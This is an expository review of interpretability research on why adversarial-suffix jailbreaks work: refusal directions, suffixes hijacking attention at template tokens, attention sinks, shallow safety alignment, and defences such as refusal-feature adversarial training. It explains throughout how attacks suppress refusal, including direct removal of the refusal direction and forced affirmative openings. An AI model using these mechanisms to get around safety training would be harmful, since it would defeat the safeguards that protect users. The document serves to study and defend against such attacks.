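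An optimized suffix that rarely works is a closer control than a random suffix, because it came from the same search as the successful ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made this comparison on four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 10,000 optimized suffixes for each. The three most successful suffixes lowered the cosine similarity substantially while the three least successful barely lowered it, so optimization alone doesn't explain the fall.

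Ball and colleagues also separated movement along the refusal direction from movement perpendicular to it. This is useful because cosine similarity can fall while the projection stays the same. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (5, 4) has a projection of 6.2 and a perpendicular part of 1.6, so its cosine similarity is 0.97. If a suffix increased the perpendicular part to 10 and left the projection at 6.2, the similarity would drop to 0.53. Raw projections avoid this problem but are hard to compare between models because, as *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) points out, the overall size of the residual stream varies with a model's depth and architecture.

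For each pair of request and suffix, Ball and colleagues calculated

push = projection without suffix − projection with suffix.

They then used a regression to predict whether a suffix would work on requests it wasn't optimized for. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and 35 in Llama 2 7B, with the other two models in between. The push remained the strongest predictor in three of the four models after the perpendicular shift and the request's original projection were added to the regression. The perpendicular shift had a smaller effect, which favoured success in two models and failure in the other two.

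Together, the predictors explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen 2.5 3B, but only 19% in Llama 3.2 1B. The refusal signal is linked to success in all four models, but in Llama 3.2 1B, whether a suffix works depends mostly on other factors.

### Attributing the signal to attention heads

Arditi and colleagues next looked for the components that write the refusal signal. The residual stream is a sum, so its projection onto the direction is also a sum:

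projection of stream = projection of starting vector + projections of all component outputs.

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution. Suppose a harmful request gives a total of 6.2, with 3 from head A, 2 from head B and 1.2 from everything else. Adding a suffix might change these contributions to 0.5, 0.4 and 1.5, for a total of 2.4. The drop comes entirely from the two heads, whose combined contribution falls by 4.1, while the contribution from everything else rises by 0.3.

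In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced their contributions compared with both no suffix and random suffixes. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix.

This shift alone could explain the weaker signal. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight the suffix gains comes from other tokens. Suppose a head gives the request a weight of 0.8, and the request would contribute 5 to the signal at full weight. The head then contributes 4. If the suffix reduces the weight on the request to 0.2, the head's contribution falls to 1, unless the suffix tokens add signal of their own.

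Attribution by projection counts only direct contributions, so it would miss an early head that supplies information a later component turns into refusal. Arditi and colleagues also observed the shift in attention but did not reverse it to see whether refusal returned. Attention knockout and activation patching provide that kind of test.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its suffix analysis as preliminary, since it covers one model and one suffix. It also acknowledges that the refusal direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Later work identifies a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction.

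### Why the signal falls whenever refusal fails

We should expect the projection to fall whenever a model stops refusing, whatever the reason, and this is the main difficulty with the measurement. Researchers define the direction as the difference between the model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, and they measure the projection just before the model chooses its first word. If the model is about to answer, its activation will probably resemble those for other requests it answers.

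As a precaution, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply represent the word "I" at the start of a refusal. But even a layer two thirds of the way through the network may reflect a decision largely made in earlier layers.

Suppose a suffix lowers the projection from 6.2 to 2.4. It may have drawn attention away from the request, so that the heads that write the refusal signal receive less information about it. It may have disrupted an earlier step at the template tokens, where the model combines the details of the request into a judgement that it is harmful. Or it may have made "Sure" so likely that later layers no longer write a refusal signal. The projection is 2.4 in every case, so it doesn't show where the failure began. Ball and colleagues' regression has the same limitation, because a larger push away from the refusal direction would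 accompany success in each case.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example of how a fall in the projection can misleadingly make it look as though an attack removed the refusal signal. The attack forces the reply to begin with "Sure, here is". Kwon measured the projection at the start of the reply in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a direction that a simple classifier had learned for recognizing harmful requests. The attack lowered the projection from 2.80 to 0.22, but forcing the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:" onto the same requests lowered it further, to −0.82.

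Kwon concludes that the projection reflects the words at the measured position and treats the fall only as an illustration. Suffix studies avoid part of this problem because the template tokens are the same in every run, although the text before them still differs.

### Restoring the signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, make a stronger claim: that very different attacks all work by suppressing this signal. They tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. These were optimized suffixes, prompts that another language model rewrote, prompts that a genetic algorithm evolved, and templates that people wrote by hand. For each attack, they calculated

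shift = mean(attacked requests) − mean(original requests).

In all but the earliest layers, the shift was much closer to the opposite of the refusal direction than chance would predict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with the refusal direction. However, Yu and colleagues included only attacks that had succeeded, so we would expect their result whether or not the attacks share a mechanism.

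Yu and colleagues then intervened while the model processed an attacked prompt, setting the component along the refusal direction back to its average value for the original harmful requests. This made all four attacks far less successful. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, hardly changed, so the models weren't refusing everything.

Restoring the signal is enough to bring back refusal in most of these cases, but this doesn't show where the attacks act. Restoring the signal could work equally well whether an attack had diverted the heads that write it or disrupted the judgement of harm those heads depend on.

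### Training models to refuse without the signal

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal signal, a model that has learned to refuse without that signal should resist them, even if it never saw a suffix in training.

To test this, Yu and colleagues trained the three models to refuse harmful requests while removing the direction about half the time. They recomputed the direction during training because it changes with the weights. As a control, they trained the same models on the same examples without removing the direction. The table shows the average verdict of three automatic graders on 400 harmful requests.

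| Attack success rate | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix: original model | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| Suffix: after ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Suffix: after training with removal | 13.3% | 16.6% | 11.6% |
| Direct removal: original model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Direct removal: after ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Direct removal: after training with removal | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

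This is better evidence than a correlation because the prediction could have failed. The training protected against direct removal of the refusal direction and also cut the success of suffixes by half or more. If suffixes had nothing to do with that direction, we might expect only the first effect. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples helped little against suffixes, so more refusal training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

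Training under any internal disturbance may make refusal sturdier, even if the disturbance doesn't target the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues also tested two methods of this kind, one that disturbs the vectors for the input tokens and one that disturbs the residual stream. On Llama 3 8B, these methods reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes to 11.8% and 9.1%, slightly better than training with the refusal direction removed. However, directly removing the refusal direction from the trained models still bypassed refusal 36.5% and 45.0% of the time. Training with a random direction removed would help to show how much the choice of direction matters. *INSEP* (2026), which compares how researchers have tested such defences, notes that Yu and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds.

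Xie and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Their defence also removes the refusal direction during training, but it uses one fixed direction and also trains the model to refuse after a reply has begun with harmful text. On Llama 3 8B with this defence, adversarial suffixes succeeded 2% of the time, and directly removing the refusal direction succeeded 0.2% of the time.

Without the added practice, directly removing the refusal direction never succeeded, but suffixes worked on 50% of requests, compared with 62% after ordinary refusal training. Since that model could refuse without the direction, suffixes must have succeeded in some way other than suppressing it, at least in the retrained model. They may work by changing the opening of the reply, which is what the suffix search optimizes and what the added practice teaches the model to recover from.

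Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, and got the opposite pattern, with suffixes succeeding 14% of the time and direct removal 75.8%. They found the recomputed directions unstable, which may explain why their direct-removal result is so far from Yu and colleagues' 10.4%. The teams also used different training data and graders, and Xie and colleagues tested suffixes on no more than 100 requests. But in both sets of experiments, a model could resist suffixes while still being vulnerable to direct removal, so the two attacks are not interchangeable.

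Some suffixes also still worked on Yu and colleagues' retrained Llama model. These suffixes often made the model answer in another language or in slang, unlike the instructions the team had used to compute the direction. The direction may therefore capture refusal best for prompts in standard English.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Yu and colleagues' method strengthens the existing refusal mechanism and does not create independent ones. On this account, a model that refuses without its main direction does not necessarily spread refusal more widely.

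In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption for a related method that disturbs the residual stream during training. The method concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions in Llama 2 7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. The two largest components of the difference between harmful and harmless activations accounted for 74% of the variation, up from 54% in the original model. When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the retrained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, training of this kind gave Llama 3 8B its strongest protection against suffixes, so greater resistance to attack is not evidence that refusal has spread over more dimensions.

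## Tracing the route from suffix to reply

Researchers can help trace a suffix's effect by cutting the connections between groups of tokens. If an attack fails once the suffix can no longer influence a certain group, the attack depended on that influence. Measuring the refusal signal cannot show where in the model the suffix first takes effect, because the signal falls whenever a suffix succeeds.

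A suffix can influence the reply by only two routes. The reply tokens can attend to the suffix directly, or they can attend to template tokens that have attended to it. The request's tokens come before the suffix, so they can't attend to it or pass on its influence. Ben-Tov and colleagues examined these routes in a study later published in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

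### A collection of strong and weak suffixes

The study uses the 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, whose universality on 741 harmful instructions ranges from almost zero to 60%. Strong suffixes alone could show how attacks work, but not what makes one stronger than another. The weak suffixes are a good comparison because they came from the same kind of search with the same objective.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took the 1,200 strings from only 300 searches, keeping strings from intermediate steps as well as the final ones, so the strings are not all independent. Those from the same search probably share many tokens, which makes statistics across the collection less certain than its size suggests.

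The grader judged the content of each reply, so an attack did not count as a success if the model wrote "Sure, here is" and then changed the subject.

### Blocking the suffix from the template tokens

In an attention knockout, researchers set the attention weights between two groups of tokens to zero and rescale the remaining weights so they still sum to one. Suppose a head at a template token gives 0.6 of its attention to the suffix, 0.3 to the request and 0.1 to everything else. Blocking the suffix raises the request's weight to 0.75 and the weight on everything else to 0.25.

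Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer, which made nearly all the attacks fail.

Much of this result follows from the architecture. The model computes the first reply token at the last template token, so once no template token can attend to the suffix, the suffix's content cannot affect that first reply token. The model then starts its reply almost as it would for the request alone, usually with a refusal. Small differences can remain because the suffix still puts extra distance between the request and the template.

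In a second, more informative version of the experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues again blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix, but also started the reply with an affirmative opening. Most of the attacks still failed, even though the model no longer had to generate "Sure" itself and the reply tokens could attend to the suffix directly.

The architecture doesn't guarantee this. If the template tokens mattered only because the model picks its first word there, supplying that word should have restored the attack. The later reply tokens must therefore depend on something else at the template tokens. With the suffix blocked, the template tokens are in nearly the same state as for a plain harmful request, so they probably still carry a signal that steers the reply back towards refusal. The knockout is consistent with a working suffix either removing that signal or writing a competing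 one that favours compliance.

### Copying the template activations

The knockout shows that these attacks need the path through the template tokens. To test whether that path is also enough, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 matched pairs of a successful and a failed attack. They copied only the activations at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, which usually made the failed attack succeed.

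Again, part of the effect is automatic. When the copied activations include the final state of the last template token, the first reply token is predicted exactly as in the successful run. Later reply tokens could differ because they can attend to the whole prompt of the failed run, but the replies were usually still harmful. Most of what distinguishes a successful attack from a failed one is therefore present at the template tokens by the time the reply begins.

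Together, the two experiments make a stronger case than either alone. A knockout can break an attack by damaging a general ability the attack relies on, such as the model's ability to follow the prompt. A coherent harmful answer is much less likely to arise by accident, so the patching result makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

### Measuring the suffix's share

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of what the template tokens receive comes from the suffix. Attention weights are a poor guide to this because a head also transforms the vectors it moves. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

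They instead added up the vectors that the attention heads of a layer actually write to a template token, grouped by the tokens they came from. The dominance score of a group is its share of the total:

dominance = (group's contribution · total) ÷ (total · total).

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 2), the request contributes (0, 1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 3), and its dot product with itself is 16 + 9 = 25. The suffix's score is (4 × 4 + 2 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.88, and the request's score is (0 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.12.

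The scores always add up to 1, but an individual score can be negative. If the suffix contributes (6, 2) and the request (−2, 1), the total is still (4, 3), but the suffix now scores 30/25, or 1.2, and the request −5/25, or −0.2. The negative score means that the request's contribution points partly against the total and the suffix's contribution outweighs it, not that the request contributed nothing.

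Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes but not which way it pushes the model, so researchers also need a measurement of direction. For example, the contribution (4, 2) projects onto the earlier refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), at 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. Because the projection is positive, this suffix would strengthen the refusal signal even though its dominance is 0.88.

Any text just before the template tokens might dominate simply because it is close to them. To check this, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six classes of suffix and found that those from the standard search had unusually high dominance. They call this effect hijacking because the suffix takes over how the template tokens gather information from the rest of the prompt.

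### How well dominance predicts universality

More dominant suffixes also tend to be more universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the suffixes on two scales and ignores the distances between them. A value of 1 means that the orders match perfectly, and 0 means that there is no consistent relationship. The correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B, with dominance measured at layer 20, and 0.62 in a Qwen model.

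Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For Gemma that is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which leaves 70% unexplained. For Qwen, about 62% is unexplained. If both measures follow a roughly normal distribution, Gemma's correlation also means that the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes is the more universal one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

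So dominance predicts universality, but many suffixes must dominate without being universal, or work on many requests with only modest dominance. One possible reason, based on the worked example, is that a dominant contribution could point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Ball and colleagues measured something closer to content, the push away from the refusal direction, but it also left much of the variation unexplained. A regression that included both measures would show whether they explain the same variation or different parts of it.

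### Weakening the suffix's influence

A correlation of this size could arise even if dominance had no effect. Longer searches might produce suffixes that are both more dominant and more universal for unrelated reasons. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore weakened the hijacking while the model processed each prompt.

Suppressing the effect cut the attack success rate in Gemma 2 2B from 60% to 9%, with only a small loss on tests of ordinary usefulness. The 60% depends on the mix of attacks sampled for this test, so it is not an estimate of how often suffixes work in general. The more important result is that suppression stopped about 85% of the attacks that would have succeeded. It at least halved the success rate in every model tested. Strengthening the effect made suffixes more universal.

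This is causal evidence that attacks depend on the suffix's strong influence, and the small loss of usefulness makes it unlikely that the intervention just broke the model. But the result fits two explanations, because suppressing the suffix's influence would defeat the attack under both. A dominant suffix might crowd out information about the request, so that too little of it reaches the template tokens to trigger refusal. Or the suffix might deliver a specific signal that cancels refusal, and suppression makes that signal too weak to work.

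### Attention lost by the request

The crowding-out explanation predicts that the request should lose attention as a suffix improves. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. For every head in every layer, they added up the weight that the last token of the input gives to the request and calculated

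attention rate = weight on request during the attack ÷ weight on request alone.

A head that normally gives the request half of its attention, but only 0.15 during the attack, has a rate of 0.3.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end, and it also fell substantially in the other three models. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the starting value acts as a control. Adding unoptimized text accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.8, and optimization accounts for the rest. This extends the work of Arditi and colleagues, who saw attention move from the request to the suffix in eight heads of one small model.

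But the median weights all heads equally, including those with no role in refusal. It also can't show whether lost attention causes compliance or only accompanies it. For further evidence, Hu and colleagues gradually replaced parts of finished jailbreak prompts with the letter "x". For suffixes and two other kinds of jailbreak, the more of the original text they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack worked. But a row of x's may draw less attention than meaningful text in any prompt, harmful or not. Repeating the test with harmless text of equal length would show how much of the pattern is specific to jailbreaks.

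Their proposed defence, attention sharpening, comes closer to a causal test. It exaggerates the differences between the attention weights on the prompt while keeping their sum the same. At one setting, this amounts to squaring the weights and rescaling them. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a request token and 0.4 on a suffix token, sharpening changes the weights to about 0.69 and 0.31. The defence reduced the success of several kinds of jailbreak and largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

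Sharpening can also move attention away from the request. If the suffix already has 0.7 of the attention and the request 0.3, the same operation raises the suffix's share to about 0.84 and cuts the request's to 0.16. Hu and colleagues recognize this and suggest that the attack may then fail because the model takes in too little of the request to give a relevant harmful answer. The success rate falls in both cases, so the drop alone does not confirm that restored attention brings refusal back.

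### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

Research on attention sinks offers a possible link between the attention the suffix draws and the refusal signal. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. The usual example is the first token of a text. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in language models of all kinds, even small ones.

According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks as well. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are the largest changes observed, and they are relative, so an 84% reduction would take a success rate from 50% to 8%. Because success rose and fell with the sinks' influence, the result is harder to dismiss as damage from the intervention.

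The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens change the residual stream along this direction, which reduces the refusal signal. These changes accumulate from layer to layer, so the effect enters at a few token positions but is distributed across layers. The direction of the changes provides the information about content that the dominance score lacks. It also favours the idea that suffixes deliver a signal against refusal, although the projection onto the refusal direction could still fall partly because heads no longer receive enough information about the request.

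Capturing attention cannot be enough to prevent refusal. Ordinary prompts contain attention sinks too, including punctuation and the chat template's own tokens, and models still refuse harmful requests in those prompts. A sink's effect must depend on both how much attention it receives and what it adds to the residual stream. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin and colleagues (2026) find that attack tokens suppress only some of the relevant heads, while others keep signalling harm.

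### Optimized tokens placed before the request

The attention account depends on where the optimized tokens sit. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized prefixes to go before the request and compared them with ordinary suffixes on five models. They used 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the grader. Prefixes worked about as well as suffixes overall. They succeeded on 35% of requests in Llama 2 7B, compared with 40% for suffixes, and on 60% in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 45%.

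In successful suffix attacks on Llama 2, the later layers attended more to the suffix, as earlier studies had found. But in successful attacks that put the optimized string before the request, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request. The other models showed the same trend, though some early layers attended more to the optimized string.

One possible explanation is that a string in front of the request can change how the model encodes the request itself, which a suffix cannot do because it comes after the request. Later tokens could then attend to the request as usual but receive altered information about it. Attention weights would look normal because they show where a head gets its information, not what that information contains.

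Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target reply, and Hu and colleagues measured it from the end of the prompt, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Even so, models can stop refusing while most of their attention remains on the harmful request. Drawing attention away from the request is one way to defeat refusal, and it is the natural one for a suffix, which sits between the request and the reply.

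### Safety training and the first reply tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer the best-known explanation of why a change at the start of the reply affects the hundreds of tokens that follow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few reply tokens, and they call this shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" refers to position in the reply, not to the layers of the network.

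In their simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues tested models with no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows this opening. Safety training could therefore achieve almost all of its visible effect by making the opening more likely, without teaching the model how to continue from it.

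To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their untrained versions, token by token, on the same harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token)),

where p is the safety-trained model's probability, q is the untrained model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose only "I" and "Sure" are possible. If the trained model gives them 0.97 and 0.03 and the untrained one 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.04. If both models give 0.9 and 0.1, it is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

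This is unsurprising given how models are trained. People who write example refusals rarely begin with half of a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it would need to recover. When Qi and colleagues began safety-trained models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of supplied tokens increased.

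On this account, a suffix succeeds because its objective targets the opening of the reply, the part that safety training changed. This fits how the search works but is hard to reconcile with the knockout experiment. If only the opening mattered, most attacks should still have worked when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an affirmative opening, but most failed.

Differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. Qi and colleagues supplied text from harmful answers, which pulls the reply towards harm more strongly than a phrase that only agrees to help. They also used older models, including Gemma 7B, a predecessor of Gemma 2. But the knockout result suggests that, at least in Gemma 2 2B, the template tokens continue to influence the reply after its opening. A suffix that changes those tokens can therefore affect both the first word and what follows it.

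Other evidence supports this less absolute version of shallow alignment. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that when researchers insert the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, the model's assessment of harm becomes easier to read at those tokens as the reply gets longer. The information is available late in the reply, even when the model is not using it to stop.

Training also affects how far into a reply the protection extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimization with a staged version and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with staged training. Staged training also made the models more resistant to forced openings. A suffix that changed only the opening should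 therefore be less effective against such models, while one that also changed the template tokens' continuing influence might lose less of its effect.

### The attack's route and the location of refusal

The knockout and patching experiments show which token positions the attack works through, but not which layers or attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the suffix acts mainly through a handful of template tokens. Its direct influence on the reply is usually neither sufficient nor necessary for the attack to work.

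Refusal also need not happen along this route. Suppose the suffix were the harmless instruction "Answer in French". Blocking it from the template tokens would stop the model from beginning its reply in French, and copying the template activations from a French run would make the reply begin in French. These results would not show that the model's knowledge of French is stored at the template tokens. Information from anywhere in the prompt has to pass through those tokens to affect the first word, so any instruction that changes that word will appear to act there.

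Experiments that don't depend on a suffix give better evidence about ordinary refusal. Leong and colleagues found that intervening on the template tokens alone can change whether a model refuses, which suggests that refusal normally relies on information gathered at those tokens. They also found that attacks disturb the signs of harmfulness there. But they could make models more resistant to jailbreaks by detaching the safety mechanism from the template, so this reliance seems to be learned in training rather than required for refusal.

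The model could be deciding whether a request is harmful at the template tokens, or those tokens could just be collecting a decision made elsewhere. The second possibility is consistent with causal attention. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model encodes the request identically with and without a suffix, and the suffix cannot change any judgement of harm formed at the request's own tokens. It can only prevent that judgement from reaching the reply or outweigh it when it does.

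## Checking whether the model still registers the harm

When a suffix gets a model to answer a harmful request, the suffix may have interfered with how the model detects harm or with how detection leads to refusal. The refusal signal falls in both cases, but in the second the model still registers the request as harmful.

A suffix comes after the request, so under causal attention it cannot change the model's representations of the request's tokens, and any sign of harm there survives. It is unclear how much of that information reaches the suffix and template tokens. Jailbreaks that reword the request or put text before it can also change the request's representations, so findings about them may not apply to suffixes.

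### Two findings that seem to conflict

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a harm signal in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. For each pair, they took the difference between the activations at the two prompts' last tokens, then extracted the main direction of those differences. This direction separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

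The classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% when Zou, Phan and colleagues added a universal suffix, even though the suffix cut Vicuna's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 99% to 16%. If the direction tracked only refusal, the classifier should have labelled most of the attacked requests harmless. They concluded that the model keeps a consistent internal concept of harmfulness, and that something else explains why it complies.

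Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied four models, including a version of Vicuna 13B, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording, and measured activations at the template token that ends the instruction. In most models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the activations' cosine similarity with this direction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B.

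The two teams probably disagree because one counted correct labels and the other measured the strength of the signal. Position doesn't explain the disagreement, since both measured near the end of the prompt. A harm signal can be much weaker under attack and still be readable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests projected to 6.4 on average and harmless ones to 1.4, so a classifier might put its threshold halfway, at 3.9. If a suffix lowers a harmful request from 6.4 to 4.5, the classifier still labels it harmful, although the signal has lost 38% of its distance from the harmless average.

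The choice of prompts may also have contributed. Unlike ShareGPT messages, AdvBench instructions are short commands, so some of the first classifier's accuracy could come from style, which a suffix doesn't change. The second study avoided this problem by matching the wording, but it measured only successful jailbreaks, which can exaggerate suppression.

In the second study, the size of the drop also didn't track how well a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak that hides the request among poetry-writing tasks caused some of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A persona jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests in Qwen1.5 14B, with a fairly small drop.

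Neither experiment shows that its direction represents harm, because a direction taken at the end of the prompt may also reflect refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery recognized this and repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops were smaller in three of the four models, as we would expect if the original direction had partly reflected refusal.

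### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token, which ends the prompt. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The last request token can already attend to the whole request, so they asked what the model adds between these two tokens.

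When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal always occur together, so these cases can't be used to tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues used these cases only to compute two group averages. They then looked at cases where the model, without any jailbreak, mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues examined two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last request token, the model's hidden states for these mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, the hidden states grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring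 positions, and both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the last request token.

They raise one objection to this reading themselves. A model might answer a harmful request because it has mistaken it for a harmless one. The last template token could then encode only the model's mistaken final assessment of harm, and the request would still group with harmless ones. An intervention is needed to rule out this possibility.

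For the intervention they defined a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the earlier position:

h = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last request token.

Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Yet adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the team couldn't use refusals to tell what each direction represents. They needed a task in which registering harm and refusing lead to different words.

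### A question that separates the two

The solution was a prompt that describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that registers the harm should answer "Certainly", whereas a push towards the language of refusal should produce "No". The table shows the typical answers.

| Request in the question | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
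|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

For the harmless request, adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", which might only mean that the intervention did nothing. The harmful request is more informative because adding the direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a stronger impression of harm should push it toward "Certainly".

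Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request produces a refusal, so the direction can't be a general push towards agreement either. The simplest explanation for both effects is that the direction changes whether the model treats the request as harmful.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the team's summary objected that answering "No" is not refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer at all. The team replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect, eliciting words whose refusing sense depends on the context. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected a mixture of real refusals and answers similar to "No". So the experiment gives good evidence that the two directions differ, but the refusal direction may represent something closer to negative wording than to a decision to decline.

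Zhao and colleagues then applied the two measurements to adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewordings and handwritten prompt templates. They scored each attacked prompt by whether it lay closer to the refused harmful requests or to the answered harmless ones. Jailbreaks were generally closer to the answered requests at the last template token, but some types were still clearly closer to the refused ones at the last request token. This suggests that those types block refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

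A detector that read only the harm signal inside Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. Training models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harm signal, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests while the signal remains.

For suffixes, the meaning of this measurement depends on where the instruction ends. At the last token of the original request, the harm signal survives regardless of the suffix. If the suffix counts as part of the instruction, the measurement is taken at the suffix's last token, and a surviving signal means that information about harm has passed from the request into the suffix.

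### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same separation with a different tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ strength₁ × vector₁ + strength₂ × vector₂ + …

Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Each vector is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts where it is strongest. One feature might respond to explosives and another to the start of an apology. A difference of means, by contrast, gives a single direction that may combine several features.

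The team studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they kept the ten features in each layer closest to the refusal direction, then selected from these the ones with the largest estimated effect on the first reply token. They treated the features selected in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as "refusal" features and those specific to some categories as "harm" features.

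Reversing and amplifying the strengths of the harm features weakened the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, and sharply lowered the probability of beginning the reply with "I". Doing the same to random sets of features 100 times as large weakened the refusal features by 5% and 19%. This is evidence that harm features drive refusal features, so an attack could prevent refusal by suppressing either set.

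The evidence for the labels is weaker than the evidence for the chain. The method considered only features that resemble the refusal direction, so it could miss features that represent harm but have little in common with refusal. It also labels a feature "harm" if it is specific to a category, without requiring it to pass a test like the inverted question.

Yeo and colleagues used these features to compare blunt harmful requests, which a model refused, with reworded versions that it answered. They repeated the comparison for rewordings that failed to get an answer.

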